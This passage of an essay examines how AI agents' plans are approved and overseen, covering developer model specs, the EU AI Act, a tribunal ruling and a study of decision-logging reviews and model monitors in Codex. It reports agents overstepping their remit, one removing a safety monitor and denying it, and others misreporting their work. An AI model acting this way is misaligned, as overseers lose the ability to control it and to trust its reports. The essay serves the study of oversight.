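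In announcing the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI put more weight on good judgement where a model's instructions don't cover the situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this edition with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. But OpenAI made one change that matters for plan approval, moving the rule about controlling side effects from a level that users can't override to one that they can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. If a user tells an agent to disregard side effects, the log should keep the user's exact words.

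In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new edition also says that a model may raise considerations that could change the user's mind, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. Horvitz's rule is more permissive because it lets a program act without asking if its confidence is high enough. The two rules may often lead to the same action, but they differ in who decides on it. If an AI under Horvitz's rule correctly guesses that the administrator wants the deletion and goes ahead, the log contains no decision by her.

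Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement about when to pause. Askell and Carlsmith warn against needless check-ins and want Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. They think a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. They also prefer that Claude raise doubts before it starts a task, because leaving work half-finished can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. The administrator could use that as an argument for a complete plan, since an AI can't object to step 15 before starting if it hasn't looked that far ahead.

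Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft puts human control ahead of completing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and it should let a job fail rather than get around a rule to finish it. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

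The three companies' rules differ, but under all of them the PocketOS agent should have reported the mismatched credentials instead of trying to fix the problem itself. It tried to fix the problem even though it was running on Claude and Anthropic had published its constitution about three months earlier.

Written rules establish what a developer expects, so users and critics can hold the developer to them. But they are weak evidence of what the model will do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The new edition tells models to stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. Only actual use can show how well models follow these instructions, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. The rules also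 don't show which arrangement prevents the most harm.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A database move wouldn't normally count as high-risk. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but a postponement agreed that year moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

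Approval at the start would almost certainly not satisfy Article 14 by itself. The article requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. Most of the abilities it lists, such as halting the system, apply only once the system is running, so someone who approves a plan and then can't see or stop the work lacks them.

But the article doesn't require a decision before every action either. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The strictest requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For other high-risk systems, approving a plan in advance could plausibly comply if it came with monitoring, a working way to stop the system and checkpoints before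 the most serious steps. This is an interpretation of the text that no court will have to test until the duty begins.

Article 26 of the Act partly answers the worry about crumple zones. It requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the organisation can't comply just by putting the name of whoever is on duty on a plan. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

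Courts and tribunals have begun to rule on who is liable for an AI's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The correct policy was on another page of the site. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia disagreed and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. It also found that he had no reason to think one page of the site was more reliable than another.

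So the airline couldn't pass the blame to its software or to a customer who had trusted it. But the ruling is a small one and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns a wrong answer given to a customer, so it offers little guidance on how a company and an agent's maker should share the loss when an employee approves the agent's plan and the company loses its own data.

### A record of who decided what

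To assign responsibility fairly, people need a record made at the time, because the agent's own account isn't enough. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin he couldn't get his data back. Constantin reports a more troubling case from October 2026. By OpenAI's account, an agent belonging to the company removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, designed a procedure for recording an agent's decisions together with the evidence for them. They added it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It has three reviews:

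- **Before a plan runs,** the agent checks whether the plan leaves open a choice that could change the result. If so, it asks the user before doing any work that depends on the answer.
- **When the work departs from the plan,** the agent notes the change. Before it ends its reply, it checks whether the change needs further testing, disclosure or the user's approval.
- **Before it reports results,** the agent checks whether the evidence supports what it is about to claim.

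Each entry in the record contains the finding, the evidence and what the agent did about it. For the second and third reviews, the agent has to examine the code and the records of what ran, and can't rely on a summary or a passed test alone.

Sun and colleagues tried the procedure on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, but the plan didn't define "best". One setting was right 70% of the time and found every case it was meant to find, while the other was right 80% of the time but missed two thirds of those cases. Without the reviews, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained its assumption at the end. With the reviews, it asked the user first. The user also preferred accuracy, so the same measure took priority, but this time the user had chosen it.

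Another task shows why a record of departures from the plan needs detail. Codex was comparing a new method with saved results from an old one when a permission error forced it to run the work a different way. The switch changed how the program generated random numbers, so the two methods were no longer tested under the same conditions. Without the reviews, Codex reported the switch but not this change. A log entry of "used fallback" would likewise have been accurate but hidden the problem. With the reviews, Codex found the change, corrected it and reran the comparison.

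In a third task, a test of the connection to an outside service passed because the program reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service. Without the reviews, Codex reported that the connection worked. This is the same mistake as treating matching record counts as proof of a good copy.

For the database move, a record along these lines might contain the following entries.

| When | Entry | What it would establish later |
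|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | The plan doesn't say how to compare the copies. The administrator chooses record counts. | She chose the check, and knew of the alternatives if the AI listed them |
| Step 8 | The usual export tool fails. The AI uses another one, with a different setting for accented letters. | The AI made the change, and nobody approved it |
| Step 10 | The counts match. Nobody has opened a delivery note. | "Copy verified" would claim too much |
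| Before step 15 | The administrator sees the three entries above and approves the deletion. | What she had in front of her when she decided |

With this record, an investigator could separate her choice of a weak check from the AI's unapproved change of tool. The last row would also count against her more heavily and more fairly than a signature on the original plan, because she would have been warned and had a chance to act.

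The evidence that such reviews work is limited. Sun and colleagues ran each of the five tasks once with the reviews and once without, and they chose tasks with a known trap. The agent also reviews its own work, so it could repeat the misunderstanding that caused the problem.

They also tested models as separate monitors. In one test, the monitors read real coding sessions, some of which contained a decision that the user should have checked. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision, but also 84% of those without one. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16% of the sessions without one, but it caught just 54% of those with one.

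If one session in ten contained such a decision, only about 11% of Luna's warnings would be justified, hardly better than picking sessions at random. About 27% of GLM-5.3's warnings would be justified, and GLM-5.3 would miss nearly half of the decisions that mattered. These figures are rough because there were only 50 sessions of each kind, but an administrator would still soon have good reason to ignore Luna's warnings.

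Longer logs wouldn't necessarily help. When three of the monitors read unorganised records, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. Arranging the evidence by task improved the average, particularly in the longest sessions. But Sun and colleagues examined the failures that remained in those sessions and found that the monitors had been given the relevant events every time and had misjudged what they meant.
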